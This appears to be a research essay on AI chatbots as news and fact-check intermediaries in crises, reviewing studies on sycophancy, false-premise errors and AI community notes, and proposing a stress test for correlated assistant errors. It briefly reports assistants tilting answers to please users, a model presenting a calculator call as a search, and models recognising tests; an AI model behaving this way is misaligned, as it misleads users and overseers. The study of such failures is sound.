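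The two problems also differ in how easily people notice them. Two members of camp A who compare answers will find that they agree, and will probably feel reassured. To discover the problem, they would have to compare answers with a member of camp B, which people do less when they distrust each other. Correcting a web page can fix a shared error from that page, but it will not stop an assistant from selecting different facts for different people.

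*Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice* presents an economic model of an AI that aims both to be accurate and to make users feel well served, so it tilts its advice towards what they would like to believe. The model suggests that even users who allow for the tilt learn less, because the AI's messages depend less on the facts. Users who underestimate the tilt mistake it for information, and their political preferences then distort what they believe to be true.

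### Evidence that chatbots moderate views

John Burn-Murdoch of the *Financial Times* reached a more hopeful conclusion in March 2026. According to an excerpt in The Living Library, every AI platform in his analysis nudged people away from the most extreme positions and towards moderate, expert-aligned ones. Grok steered conversations towards the centre-right, and GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek steered them towards the centre-left. They did so even when they knew the user's politics. UnHerd (2026) called the analysis "at best, questionable" on methodological grounds, so the result is plausible but not established.

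If it is right, it fits the table's row for mild accommodation. Bisbee and colleagues would then see answers that differ between users, while Burn-Murdoch would see answers that pull both extremes towards the centre.

The strongest evidence that a chatbot can reduce false beliefs comes from an experiment that Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand published in *Science* in 2024. More than 2,000 Americans described a conspiracy theory they believed and then discussed it with GPT-4 Turbo for three rounds. Their belief in it fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. The experiments on sycophancy all provide much weaker evidence of lasting change. But the researchers had instructed the model to argue against the theory, and an ordinary assistant might not do so as thoroughly.

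The same power to persuade can work in either direction. LSE's *Chatbots can influence political views, new study finds* (2025) reports that arguments packed with information changed political opinions the most, but the most persuasive arguments tended to be the least accurate.

Corrections may also be less effective in a disputed election than in a calm experiment. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, had 2,144 Americans discuss an economic misconception with ChatGPT. ChatGPT was less persuasive when participants first read a short message saying that it was biased against their side. A losing candidate who calls the assistants biased could therefore make their corrections less persuasive to the supporters who most need them.

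### From extreme attitudes to violence

For assistants to cause political violence in this way, a conversation would have to make someone's view more extreme, the change would have to last, and it would have to lead to acceptance of violence and then to an act. Rathje and colleagues provide good evidence for the first step only, and firmer views on gun control or healthcare are quite different from a willingness to hurt someone.

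Bisbee and colleagues found that chatbots sometimes encouraged users to act on their views. Annotators saw at least implicit encouragement in 66% or more of ChatGPT's conversations with each type of simulated user. But the annotators labelled only how strong the encouragement was, not whether the action was peaceful, and no real person received it. De la Fuente and colleagues tested later models with single questions and found none that suggested actions that could disrupt an election.

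Suppose, for illustration, that a million users of an assistant hold extreme political views and that one in 100,000 of them will commit an act of violence, which makes ten attackers. If the assistant increased the number of extremists by 10%, and the new extremists were as likely to act as the others, there would be 11. The extra attack would matter greatly to its victims, but no survey or experiment on attitudes could detect it, and it would fall far short of mass violence.

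Mass mobilisation also requires coordination, because people need to know where and when to go and to expect that others will be there. The crowd that attacked the US Capitol on 6 January 2021 formed after a rally with a public date and place, nearly two years before ChatGPT was released. A private conversation can make someone angrier, but it doesn't show them how many others are just as angry. Social media does that far better, as the Los Angeles posts did for millions of people. An assistant would come closer to filling this role if it agreed that the election was stolen and also told everyone who asked where the protest was.

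## Do assistants correct more rumours than they spread?

Assistants probably correct more rumours than they spread when reporters have had time to check the rumours. The best assistants answer most questions about the day's news correctly and reject most foreign propaganda, and in one large experiment their fact checks made people's beliefs more accurate. But assistants often accept a false detail in a question, and people are most likely to ask such questions early in a crisis, before anyone has published a correction.

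### Why assistants might calm a crisis

An assistant can answer a worried person before anyone else does. In Wack and Warren's sample, Grok typically replied in 59 seconds, while the typical community note appeared more than seven hours after the first question. Grok gave about thirty answers for every post on which X displayed a note.

Assistants also confirm true claims, which other fact-checking systems rarely do. When people questioned posts, Grok judged about half of them accurate. Volunteers wrote 2,981 notes confirming posts in the sample, but under X's rules only notes that call a post misleading can be shown publicly. Across 39 professional fact-checking organisations, only 8% of verdicts were "true". Someone who wrongly doubts an evacuation order may be in great danger, and an assistant may be the only checker that confirms it.

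She would still have to decide whether to trust the answer. Only 30% of Grok's answers named a source or gave a link. Another 60% referred vaguely to reports or searches, and the rest offered no evidence. Researchers have measured whether such answers are accurate and whether people believe them, but not whether they make people less afraid.

### Fact checks on X

In *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026) collected every English-language fact-checking request that X users sent to Grok or Perplexity between February and September 2025. The 1,671,841 requests made up 7.6% of all interactions with the two bots and were mostly about politics, economics and current events.

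When both bots rated the same post, they agreed 52.6% of the time. In 13.6% of cases, one called the post true and the other called it false. At least one of them must have been wrong each time, so their rates of serious error must average at least 6.8%. The true average is probably higher, because this minimum excludes posts that both bots got wrong in the same way.

The researchers also compared the bots with human fact-checkers on 100 posts. Grok's ratings matched the fact-checkers' 54.5% of the time and Perplexity's did so 57.7% of the time, while the fact-checkers matched one another only 64.0% of the time. The gap was statistically significant, but it almost disappears in a later version of the study, which Wack and Warren cite. On 188 posts, Grok 3 agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time, and the fact-checkers agreed among themselves 59.3% of the time. Similar agreement does not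 prove similar accuracy, though, since fact-checkers may differ over borderline labels while a bot makes plain mistakes.

The same study provides the best direct evidence that assistants help. In an experiment with 1,592 Americans, reading AI fact checks made people's beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact checks have in other studies.

Party loyalty affected which bot people asked and how they reacted to its answers. Republicans were much more likely than Democrats to ask Grok for a fact check, and the reverse was true of Perplexity. Both bots were more likely to rate a post inaccurate if it came from a Republican-leaning account. In the experiment, Democrats and Republicans reacted differently to Grok's fact checks when they knew Grok had written them, but not to Perplexity's. In a disputed election, a correct answer might therefore convince one party's supporters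 and not the other's simply because of which bot gave it.

*Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2023) reports an older, less encouraging experiment, in which people saw a language model's verdicts on political headlines. The model identified 90% of the false headlines, but its verdicts did not significantly improve people's ability to tell true headlines from false ones, whereas human fact checks did. When the model wrongly labelled a true headline false, people believed that headline less. Assistants have improved a great deal since then, but one that catches nearly every false claim can still do little good if it also casts doubt on true ones.

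### Questions about the day's news

Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, tested six chatbots with web search on news that was only hours old. Over 14 days in February 2026, they drew 2,100 multiple-choice questions from each day's articles on six regional BBC services. Gemini 3 Flash answered 95.6% correctly, Grok 4 95.0%, Gemini 3 Pro 93.7%, Claude 4.5 Sonnet 90.4% and GPT-5 85.0%. GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller model, answered 69.0% correctly.

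The test questions came with a list of possible answers, which a frightened user does not get. When the researchers repeated one day's test without the options, accuracy fell from 86.9% to about 71%. The test was also easier than many real questions would be because the BBC's stories are easy to find on the web. On the other hand, the questions required exact figures, quotations and places, most of which a resident can do without if she learns whether to leave.

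Every chatbot did worst in Hindi, where average accuracy was 79.3%, compared with 88.9% to 91.3% for the other five services. The models could read and write Hindi well, but their searches often returned English pages on the same subject with different details. English Wikipedia was the source they cited most for Hindi questions. For example, a BBC Hindi article said that Indians make up 7% of the world's merchant sailors. One chatbot found an English industry site that put the share at 10–12%, and answered 10%.

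Similar substitutions recurred in chatbots from all four companies, so retrieval was a common cause of error. GPT-4o mini got nearly half of the Hindi questions wrong, so a Hindi speaker using it would have done much better by switching to another chatbot. But the other five chatbots were still wrong on about 16% of Hindi questions, compared with 5% to 8% for the other services. The gap may be smaller in India, because the researchers sent all their questions from servers in the United States. Part of the gap is also because the Hindi service carried more local stories, which the chatbots handled badly in every language.

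Across all languages, more than 70% of errors occurred because the chatbot found no useful page or the wrong one. Turning off web search lowered accuracy on the US and Canadian questions by 31 to 46 percentage points. These chatbots are therefore good at reporting facts, which is useful in a crisis, but only after journalists have established those facts.

### When the question contains a false detail

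The researchers then changed one detail in questions about real events and tested four of the chatbots again. One question began with the true statement that all nine people missing after an avalanche near Lake Tahoe had been found dead, then asked who made up the group of six survivors. One of the options was the BBC's description of the nine victims. The correct answer was a sixth option, "Insufficient information to answer".

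| Chatbot | Correct on ordinary questions, all languages | Flagged the false detail | Chose the right response despite it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 95.0% | 59% | 70% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.7% | 80% | 55% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 90.4% | 78% | 46% |
| GPT-5 | 85.0% | 36% | 19% |

The last column makes the chatbots look worse than they would to a user. Claude often recognised that the question was wrong but still picked a wrong option, and a person reading its explanation would at least have been warned. The middle column is a better guide to the danger. It shows that GPT-5 failed to flag 64% of the false details and Gemini 3 Pro 20%. The test covered only 100 English questions per chatbot, and all four models have since been replaced.

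This weakness matters most in a crisis because more questions then contain false details. On ordinary US and Canadian questions, Gemini 3 Pro was wrong about 4% of the time and GPT-5 about 12%. Suppose 5% of questions contain a false detail in calm times and 40% do in a crisis.

| Chatbot | Misleading answers in calm times | Misleading answers in a crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 5% | 10% |
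| GPT-5 | 15% | 33% |

The share of misleading answers roughly doubles, although neither chatbot has become worse. The errors also become more alike. In calm times, about a fifth of GPT-5's misleading answers would come from accepting a false detail, and people would be mistaken about many different things. In the crisis, more than three-quarters would come from accepting a false detail, and if those details came from one popular rumour, most of the misleading answers would support it.

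### Foreign propaganda and search engines

Chatbots resisted false premises much better in a test described in NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026). In July 2026, NPR and NewsGuard asked six chatbots about 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025. They asked two questions about each story, one neutral and one that assumed it was true. The chatbots clearly debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. For instance, when asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had actually shelled, all six pointed out the faulty premise.

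NPR also ran the questions through four search engines. False stories went unchallenged less often in chatbot answers than on the first page of search results, even though the scoring favoured the search engines. A page passed if even one relevant link did not repeat the story uncritically, whether or not a user would have clicked on it.

The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse than either. Google's summaries debunked most of the stories, but when Microsoft Bing showed a summary, it usually failed to debunk the story. Some readers would therefore have been better off with the links alone. Google objected that the questions were rare and that many of the "failed" answers gave useful context.

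Some answers contained a warning that a hurried reader would miss. Meta AI repeated a false story about Ukrainian soldiers staying illegally in France and attributed it to a French magazine that had never published it. Meta AI mentioned in the sixth paragraph of its answer that it could find no official confirmation.

The age of the stories probably explains much of the difference from the BBC-based test. Some were months old, NewsGuard had already investigated them all, and the false premise was usually the whole story rather than one detail in a true one. Morgan Wack told NPR that AI tools make more mistakes when dubious sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. Sources are like that in the first hours of a crisis, so an assistant that refutes a rumour more than a week later may well have repeated it early on.

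### Community notes written by AI

Since September 2025, X has let AI accounts write community notes, which human volunteers rate as usual. For *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) built an AI note writer that used Grok to search for evidence and GPT-5 mini to write. It wrote no note on about 36% of the posts it examined, because they did not seem misleading or there was too little evidence. Over three months, it published 1,614 notes, which the researchers compared with 1,332 human notes on the same posts.

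Volunteers on the left, on the right and in the centre all rated the AI notes more helpful on average than the human ones. They were more likely to praise the AI notes' sources and neutral language, but they marked AI and human notes "incorrect" about equally often. The advantage therefore seems to come more from sourcing and tone than from accuracy. Volunteers also called the AI notes unnecessary more often, frequently because the AI had taken a joke literally. On posts about AI-generated content, the AI notes had little or no advantage, which is a serious limitation because many wartime rumours involve fake pictures.

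According to the R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes*, X publicly displayed 18.0% of AI notes and 8.9% of human ones from September 2025 to March 2026. In Li and Bakker's raw figures, the AI share was lower, at 13.1% compared with 18.0% for human notes. This was partly because X let their AI writer see a post only after enough users had flagged it, so its notes usually came later and collected fewer ratings.

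Automation has not made the process noticeably faster, since AI and human notes both have to wait for volunteers. The median time to a verdict was 6.0 hours for AI notes and 6.3 hours for human notes, which is a long time in an evacuation.

AI-written community notes could also become a new common cause of errors. Li and Bakker cite a May 2026 report that eight bots were writing half of all community notes. Their own AI note writer relied on Grok for evidence, and 2.6% of the human notes in their sample cited Grok directly. Grok in turn cites community notes, as it did with the fake airport video, so a mistake by Grok could enter a note and come back to Grok as apparent confirmation. Human raters should stop most such notes, but a note can do harm before they finish rating it. Columbia Journalism Review describes a mistaken note about a protest video. A screenshot of the note spread before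 it was fully rated, which led people to accuse the broadcaster MSNBC of manipulation.

### Why published error rates differ so much

Studies of the same few assistants report failure rates from about 4% to 90%, mostly because they use different questions and define failure differently.

| Study | Task | What counted as failure | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suzgun and colleagues | Ordinary questions about the day's news | A wrong option | 4–15% for the five best chatbots |
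| Suzgun and colleagues | Questions with one false detail | Not flagging the detail | 20–64% |
| NPR | Questions about foreign propaganda | Anything short of a clear debunking | About 25% |
| NewsGuard, January 2026 | Questions about ten false claims in the news | Repeating the claim | Over 28% |
| Renault and colleagues | Rating posts on X | A rating that differed from a fact-checker's | 42–46% (36% among fact-checkers) |
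| Forum AI, in Bloomberg Law | Questions about elections | A factual error, a partisan lean or a poor source | 90% |

The choice of claims matters because an assistant can be good at spotting false claims and bad at recognising true ones, or the other way round. All ten of NewsGuard's claims were false, so a chatbot that called everything false would have got a perfect score. The same chatbot would have been wrong about roughly half of the posts that people asked about on X, if Grok's verdicts are right. Language also matters. In another NewsGuard test, which included a false claim about Taiwan's president, chatbots failed 33% of the time in Mandarin and 24% in English.

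Scoring can change a result just as much. Grok and Perplexity agreed on 52.6% of posts in Renault and colleagues' data, but on about 82% in a check by Wack and Warren, which included only posts on which both systems could reach a clear verdict. The Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* used a stricter test, in which models had to predict which of six labels, from "True" to "Pants on Fire", the fact-checking site PolitiFact had given to each of more than 6,000 claims. A model can miss the label and still give a user a substantially correct answer.

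Chatbots' error rates are hard to compare over time because the share of questions they refuse changes. NewsGuard (2025) found that chatbots repeated false claims 35% of the time in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier. *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time* (beSpacific, 2025) reports that the share of questions they declined to answer fell from 31% to zero over the same period. In 2024, chatbots therefore answered 69 of every 100 questions, and 18 of those answers, or 26%, were false. If they had answered every question that year with the same reliability, the rate would have risen by 9 percentage points, from 26% to 35%, instead of 17. Searching the web let chatbots answer questions they had previously refused, but it also exposed them to false pages.

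Finally, researchers may not be testing the product people use. OpenAI and Google objected that Full Fact had used developer interfaces instead of the ordinary apps. But such tests do not always make assistants look worse. Renault and colleagues found that versions of Grok reached through a developer interface agreed with fact-checkers more often than the public bot on X did.

### What people would have believed otherwise

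An error rate cannot show by itself whether an assistant does more good than harm, because people without one also believe false things. Suppose a share b of the people who ask about a false rumour would have believed it anyway. The assistant confirms the rumour to a share w of them, and a share s accept whatever it tells them. The share who end up believing the rumour is

(1 − s) × b + s × w

The assistant therefore reduces false belief whenever w is smaller than b. An assistant that is wrong about a rumour a quarter of the time helps on balance if more than a quarter of its users would otherwise have believed the rumour. DFRLab found that about a third of Grok's early answers accepted the fake video of airport damage as real, so Grok reduced false belief there only if more than a third of the people asking would otherwise have been fooled. That is quite possible, but nobody measured it.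 People who ask "is this true?" may already be sceptical, which would lower b and mean that an assistant has to be wrong less often to help.

The rule assumes that people accept right and wrong answers equally readily, and that assistants don't change what people would otherwise have read. The second assumption may be wrong. Indicator, a news site that covers online deception, describes a study by Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou of the three months after Grok's launch on X. Requests for community notes, notes written, ratings and contributors all fell below the levels that earlier trends predicted. If Grok caused the decline, some of its corrections replaced human ones. The evidence is mixed. Bobek and colleagues found that questions to Grok about a post did not predict whether it would later receive corrections, and the R Street Institute found that the number of human notes stayed fairly steady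 while AI notes multiplied.

### When the net effect is probably good

Assistants most likely do more good than harm when a rumour is in words, reliable outlets have covered it in the user's language, and the assistant searches the web. NPR's test met those conditions fairly well, and the chatbots did better than the search results many people would have read instead. Their net effect is much less certain for a new picture or video, a local detail, or a false addition to a true story. Similarly, Indicator says Grok may be right more often than wrong over many posts, but strongly advises against relying on it for a single verdict about fast-moving news or images of a conflict.

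Even where assistants reduce false beliefs on average, they can still give everyone the wrong answer about one rumour. Suppose 40% of users would believe each of four false rumours, half of them accept the assistant's answer, and the assistant is wrong 25% of the time overall.

| How the errors fall | Belief in three of the rumours | Belief in the fourth | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 40% | 40% | 40% |
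| A quarter of users get a wrong answer about each rumour | 32.5% | 32.5% | 32.5% |
| All users get a wrong answer about the fourth rumour only | 20% | 70% | 32.5% |

If all the wrong answers are about the fourth rumour, far more people believe it than would have without an assistant, even though false belief falls on average. The fourth rumour is likely to be one that reporters have not yet covered, because assistants are most likely to fail together on such claims. Early in a disaster, that could be a claim about which road is safe.

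## How can synchronized harm be tested before a crisis?

Researchers could put several assistants through the same simulated crisis, much as regulators stress-test banks, and count how many users the assistants would mislead at once. Most components of such a test already exist separately. The hardest tasks are controlling what the assistants find on the web and predicting how people who are frightened would react to the answers.

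### What bank stress tests do

Most tests of assistants score each answer separately and report an average, which can hide a burst of identical errors. Suppose people send an assistant a billion messages in a day, and 4,000 of them ask whether the smoke from a burning industrial plant is poisonous. If all 4,000 answers are wrong, that is only one message in 250,000, so the day's error rate hardly changes. Asking the question once in a test doesn't show whether a wrong answer is a chance error or one that every resident will get.

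Bank regulators test many banks against the same hypothetical crisis. In its latest annual test, the Federal Reserve (2026) applied a recession scenario to 32 large banks in which unemployment rose to 10%, house prices fell by 30% and commercial property prices fell by 39%. Together the banks would have lost more than $708 billion, but all of them would have stayed above their minimum capital requirements. The Federal Reserve's *Results for Banks under the Severely Adverse Scenario* gives figures for each bank and for all of them together, so readers can tell one bank's weakness from a problem that many share.

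The Bank of England (2024) tested how firms make each other's problems worse in a crisis, which adding up their losses does not show. It gave about 50 banks, insurers, pension schemes, hedge funds and other firms the same scenario, a ten-day market shock, and asked over several rounds how they would respond. Their combined actions amplified the shock. Many funds also expected to borrow extra money that the banks did not intend to lend. A test of AI assistants could also run in rounds, with some of the wrong answers from the first round added to the posts that assistants can find in the second.

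The Bank's exercises are also a possible model for involving companies that no regulator can compel to take part. According to Reuters, its 2026 exercise covers more than 40 firms, including 17 asset managers that volunteered even though the Bank does not regulate them. AI companies could volunteer for a crisis test in the same way, though a company that expected to do badly would have little reason to.

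### A crisis test in seven steps

1. Write a timeline of the crisis that separates true facts, false claims and things nobody knows yet. Bank regulators write scenarios, but an hour-by-hour version for assistants is a proposal.
2. Collect questions that worried people ask, including some with false premises. Developers already reuse real conversations, and academics already write questions with false premises.
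3. Put each question to each assistant many times. Researchers have done this with copies of small models, but Full Fact and many others asked commercial assistants each question only once at each stage.
4. Object to the answers over several turns, as researchers did in the UNESCO climate test.
5. Control what each assistant finds when it searches. Developers can simulate search tools for their own models, but doing so for several companies' assistants together is a proposal.
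6. Run all the assistants at the same point in the timeline. The same-day news audit described by Stanford HAI did something similar with real news.
7. Release a correction at a known minute and time how long each assistant takes to adopt it. DFRLab timed Grok's use of a community note during a real war, but a controlled version is a proposal.

For the burning plant, the timeline might look like this.

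| Time | What is true | What assistants can find |
|---|---|---|
| 18:00 | The plant catches fire | Nothing |
| 18:20 | Nobody has died | A post claiming that officials are hiding 40 deaths |
| 18:50 | The smoke is dangerous south of the plant only | A statement that officials are measuring the smoke |
| 19:30 | The same | Air readings for each district |
| 20:15 | Three people are hurt and nobody has died | A hospital statement denying the deaths, and the false post |

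The correct answer changes during the evening. At 18:50, an assistant should say that nobody has published air readings yet and pass on any official precautions, but by 19:30 the same answer would be a failure. Testers would therefore need a separate scoring key for each time, and they should mark a confident guess as an error even if it is right.

### Where the questions come from

Questions people have already asked are the best source of realistic tests, and OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a way to use them. The company takes recent ChatGPT conversations, removes identifying details, deletes the old model's last reply and has a new model write a replacement. It then looks for problems in the new replies and estimates how often they will occur after release. OpenAI analysed about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to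 March 2026.

Reusing real conversations also makes a test harder for models to recognise, which matters because recent models often suspect they are being tested. GPT-5.2 labelled conventional tests as tests almost every time, but it labelled real and replayed conversations as tests only about 5% of the time.

OpenAI warns that past conversations may not match what people ask after a "world event". A crisis test should therefore use conversations from an earlier emergency, such as the first days of the 2026 war with Iran, instead of a sample from ordinary weeks. It should also include conversations with attached files, because wartime questions are often about pictures or video. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, the technical paper on OpenAI's method by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, explains that they had to leave such conversations out.

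OpenAI acknowledges that outside researchers generally can't get private conversations. The company tried 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection, as a substitute. Forecasts based on WildChat were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent ChatGPT conversations. That is good enough for rough estimates of everyday behaviour, but a general collection may contain few questions from any particular emergency. Questions people ask Grok in public are easier to collect, though they are probably shorter and more neutral than what people ask in private.

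Companies often object that testers ask unusual questions. Google said this about the foreign propaganda test by NPR and NewsGuard, and the search company DuckDuckGo made a similar criticism. The objection is fair if someone presents the failure rate as the rate for everyday use, but it is weaker for a crisis test, because thousands of people may suddenly ask a question that hardly anyone asked the week before.

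### How many answers a test needs

Testers need to ask the same question many times to tell an error that only some users get from one that nearly everyone gets. If an assistant misleads 30% of the people who ask about a claim, 50 repeats will usually give an estimate between about 17% and 43%, which is precise enough to make that distinction. Rare errors need more repeats, because even if 100 answers contain no error, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 3%.

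Suppose the test covers 200 claims and words the question about each in three ways, assuming the claim is true, assuming it is false, and neutrally. Putting each version to four assistants 50 times at each of five points in the timeline would require 600,000 answers. That is less than half the number of conversations OpenAI analysed, so a large company could manage it, though it would be expensive for a university. A smaller team should probably cut repeats before claims, because the worst failures may affect only a few claims, and a short list could miss them all.

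### Controlling what assistants find

Retrieval deserves the most attention in testing because failed or misdirected searches caused most of the errors in the same-day news audit. Stanford HAI reports that when a model did find the right source, it almost always extracted the right answer. A test also has to let the assistant decide whether to search, because CJR blamed inconsistent searching for ChatGPT's denial that US forces had captured Maduro.

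Testers can connect each assistant to a simulated search engine that returns only pages available at that point in the timeline. This is safer than putting false pages on the live web, which could mislead real people. The search results should include irrelevant and contradictory pages. *DisastQA* criticises some standard question-answering tests because they give models relatively clean evidence, without the uncertainty common in a crisis.

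OpenAI has shown that a convincing simulation is possible for a different task, testing coding agents. One model imitated the tools the agents used, drawing on records of earlier sessions, and another tried to tell simulated sessions from real ones. Extra records and access raised the rate at which simulated sessions passed as real from 11.6% to 49.5%, where 50% would mean the two were indistinguishable.

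Simulations can still produce badly wrong estimates. Williams and colleagues forecast that GPT-5.4 would use a web browser as a calculator and present this as a search in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies in ordinary ChatGPT conversations. The real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Differences between the simulated and real environments caused most of their largest forecasting errors. A crisis test would depend heavily on simulated searches, so testers should first check that the simulation reproduces how the assistants answered questions about a past event.

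Assistants also can't all open the same pages. In the news audit, Grok 4 cited the BBC in 28.5% of its answers, while GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet almost never did. The BBC restricts automated copying of its pages, so companies that comply will cite it less. Giving every assistant the same pages would remove this difference and could make the errors look more correlated than they would be in a real crisis. Testers could run the scenario once with identical pages and once with each assistant's usual access. If errors were more correlated with identical pages, that would suggest that shared sources can cause shared errors.

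Outsiders can connect a simulated search engine to a model through a developer interface, but OpenAI and Google have objected that such tests do not reproduce their ordinary apps. Testing the apps themselves with a simulated search engine would require the companies' help.

### What to measure

| Measure | How to calculate it |
|---|---|
| Share of users misled | For each claim, the rate of misleading answers from each assistant, weighted by its share of users |
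| Worst 1% of claims | The average share of users misled on the 1% of claims with the highest shares |
| Error correlation | How strongly two assistants tend to be wrong on the same claims |
| Answer shift per unit of lean | The change in the answer divided by the change in the user's lean |
| Time to correction | Minutes from when the correction becomes available until fewer than 5% of answers are misleading |

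Weighting results by each assistant's share of users matters because a failure in a popular assistant affects more people. Suppose four assistants have 60%, 25%, 10% and 5% of users, and they give misleading answers to 90%, 10%, 80% and 0% of those who ask about a claim. The simple average is 45%, but 64.5% of all users who ask receive a misleading answer. To learn how many people believe these answers, researchers would have to show them to people.

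The worst 1% of 200 claims is only two claims, so the measure would depend heavily on which claims the testers chose. With 1,000 claims, the worst 1% would be ten. Testers should also collect new answers to the worst claims before reporting a figure, because some will have looked especially bad by chance.

Testers can measure the effect of a user's lean by scoring answers on the scale used earlier, where 0 is what the evidence supports and 1 is complete belief in a cover-up. Suppose the average answer scores −0.25 for users who lean fully against the cover-up, 0.05 for neutral users and 0.35 for users who fully believe in it. The answer then shifts by 0.3 per unit of lean. The 0.05 for neutral users is a separate error that reducing accommodation would not remove.

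When measuring time to correction, testers should keep repeating the question for at least several hours after the first right answer and record whether the assistant returns to the false claim. Grok, for example, sometimes called the fake airport video real even after it had begun citing the correction.

### An example with four assistants

Suppose four assistants each get 20 of 200 claims (10%) wrong. If their errors are independent, the expected number of claims on which all four fail is 200 × 0.1⁴, or 0.02, and the probability of even one such claim is about 2%. If all four fail on six claims, chance is not a believable explanation, so the errors must have a common cause.

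That cause could be that some claims are hard, which was the baseline objection raised earlier. Suppose 20 of the 200 claims are so hard that each assistant gets 15 of them wrong, and each gets five of the other 180 wrong. The expected number of claims that all four get wrong is about 20 × 0.75⁴, or 6.3, even if the assistants have nothing else in common.

Testers should add 200 claims from calm times that are as difficult as the crisis claims. People should judge the difficulty, because Jo and colleagues found that estimates based on the models' own failures can hide shared errors. For example, fact-checkers could check the claims using the same pages as the assistants, and testers could then match crisis claims with calm-time claims on which the fact-checkers disagreed equally often. The panel should also include assistants from several developers, so that testers can spot errors shared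 among one company's assistants.

| Claims | Each assistant wrong | All four wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Crisis claims, expected if errors are independent | 20 | 0.02 |
| Crisis claims, expected if 20 are very hard | 20 | 6.3 |
| Crisis claims, observed | 20 | 6 |
| Calm-time claims of equal difficulty, observed | 20 | 1 |

Six shared failures against one is weak evidence that the crisis makes the assistants fail together, even though their average accuracy is the same. If the crisis made no difference, at least six of seven shared failures would fall on the crisis side about one time in 16. With 1,000 claims of each kind and the same rates, the split would be 30 to five, and a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about once in 90,000 tests.

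Both calculations treat the claims as separate. If all six shared failures came from one false post, they would be closer to one event than to six. A good test would therefore use several unrelated scenarios, such as a fire, an epidemic and a disputed vote count.

Testers could then look for the cause by changing one thing at a time and asking about the six claims again.

| Change | Likely cause if the shared failures disappear |
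|---|---|
| Remove the false post from the search results | Retrieval of the same bad source |
| Ask neutral questions | False premises or accommodation |
| Add a page with the right answer | Missing information |

If the failures persist after all three changes, similar training becomes a more likely explanation. Several causes could also act together, in which case no single change would remove all the failures.

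### Why correlation must be measured under stress

Assistants whose errors look independent on an ordinary day could still fail together in a crisis. In their 2026 paper on financial stability, Nagaraj and Lee show how this could happen to AI agents that don't share a model, prompt or tool.

In the paper's model, each agent causes some harm through its own random errors and adds a fraction λ of the average harm the other agents cause, where λ measures how much agents defer to one another. If an agent's own errors cause harm of 0.15 on average, the average harm across a very large group is 0.15/(1 − λ), because individual errors average out. In the paper's example, λ is 0.1 in normal conditions and rises to 0.6 under stress, which occurs 3% of the time.

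| Conditions | λ | Average harm |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.1 | 0.167 |
| Stress | 0.6 | 0.375 |
| All conditions | – | 0.173 |
| Worst 5% of cases | – | 0.292 |

Testing only in normal conditions would show harm of 0.167 every time and miss the danger. Testing only under stress would show more harm, but the agents' errors would still look independent. The correlation appears only when testers compare the two conditions, because all the agents become more harmful at the same moment. This is another reason to include calm-time claims in a crisis test.

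Replacing some of the agents with different models would not help in this example, because the agents already have nothing in common. Separating the agents into groups would help only if the groups came under stress at different times, which is unlikely in a single crisis.

Nagaraj and Lee call the rise in deference a conjecture and note that no experiment has tested it. They suggest repeating Hansen and Lee's trading experiment with less time to decide, conflicting private signals or a higher penalty for being wrong alone. Testers could also add popular posts and other assistants' answers to an assistant's search results, then measure how much its answers change. If they change more when official information is missing than when it is plentiful, that would give the conjecture some support.

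*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* provides experimental evidence that a shared false story can turn useful agreement among AI agents into shared error. The agents traded an asset after seeing a signal of its true value. With ordinary market commentary, every order from all three models pushed the price in the right direction. When all the agents instead read eight comments claiming that the signal was 25% to 30% too high, the share of correct orders fell to 68% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 54% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 42% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. When AI agents made up the whole market, the average pricing error was five to seven times its baseline.

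The experiment was deliberately harsh, with unanimous comments telling the agents to trade on the lower value and only copies of one model in each market. It shows that good results in calm conditions do not guarantee good results in a crisis, though not how often such failures would occur. *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (2026) placed agents in three simplified financial problems where each agent's best choice depended on what the others did. It found collective failures across several families of models, so the danger is not limited to copies of one model.

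### Can simulated users stand in for people?

Language models are the obvious choice for writing the users' questions and objections in a test with hundreds of thousands of conversations. Researchers could give each simulated user an age, a neighbourhood and a suspicion, then let it talk to the assistants. They could also let the simulated users read each other's posts to see whether a rumour spreads. The results would be useful only if the simulated users behaved like people.

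The song experiment by Hashemi and colleagues followed the design of an earlier experiment on people, which makes it useful for checking simulated crowds against real ones. How realistic the simulated crowd was depended heavily on the model. When songs were listed in order of popularity, GPT-5's choices shifted from its independent choices about as much as people's did. Gemma 3 4B's choices shifted more than eight times as much. Models that reason before answering generally herded less than those that don't. A tester who simulated a city with Gemma might therefore predict a mass rush that would not appear in a simulation with GPT-5.

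A match on one measure does not guarantee a match on others. When shown only popularity counts, all 13 models, including GPT-5, produced outcomes that varied more between parallel worlds than people's did. In 12 of the 13, the first 30 agents' recommendations also predicted later popularity better than the songs' independent appeal did. Among people, this was true only when the list was ranked.

Simulated users that run on the same model as one of the assistants may be unusually likely to accept that assistant's mistakes, or may fail to ask the question that would expose them. Testers should run the simulated users on several models and check whether the results change.

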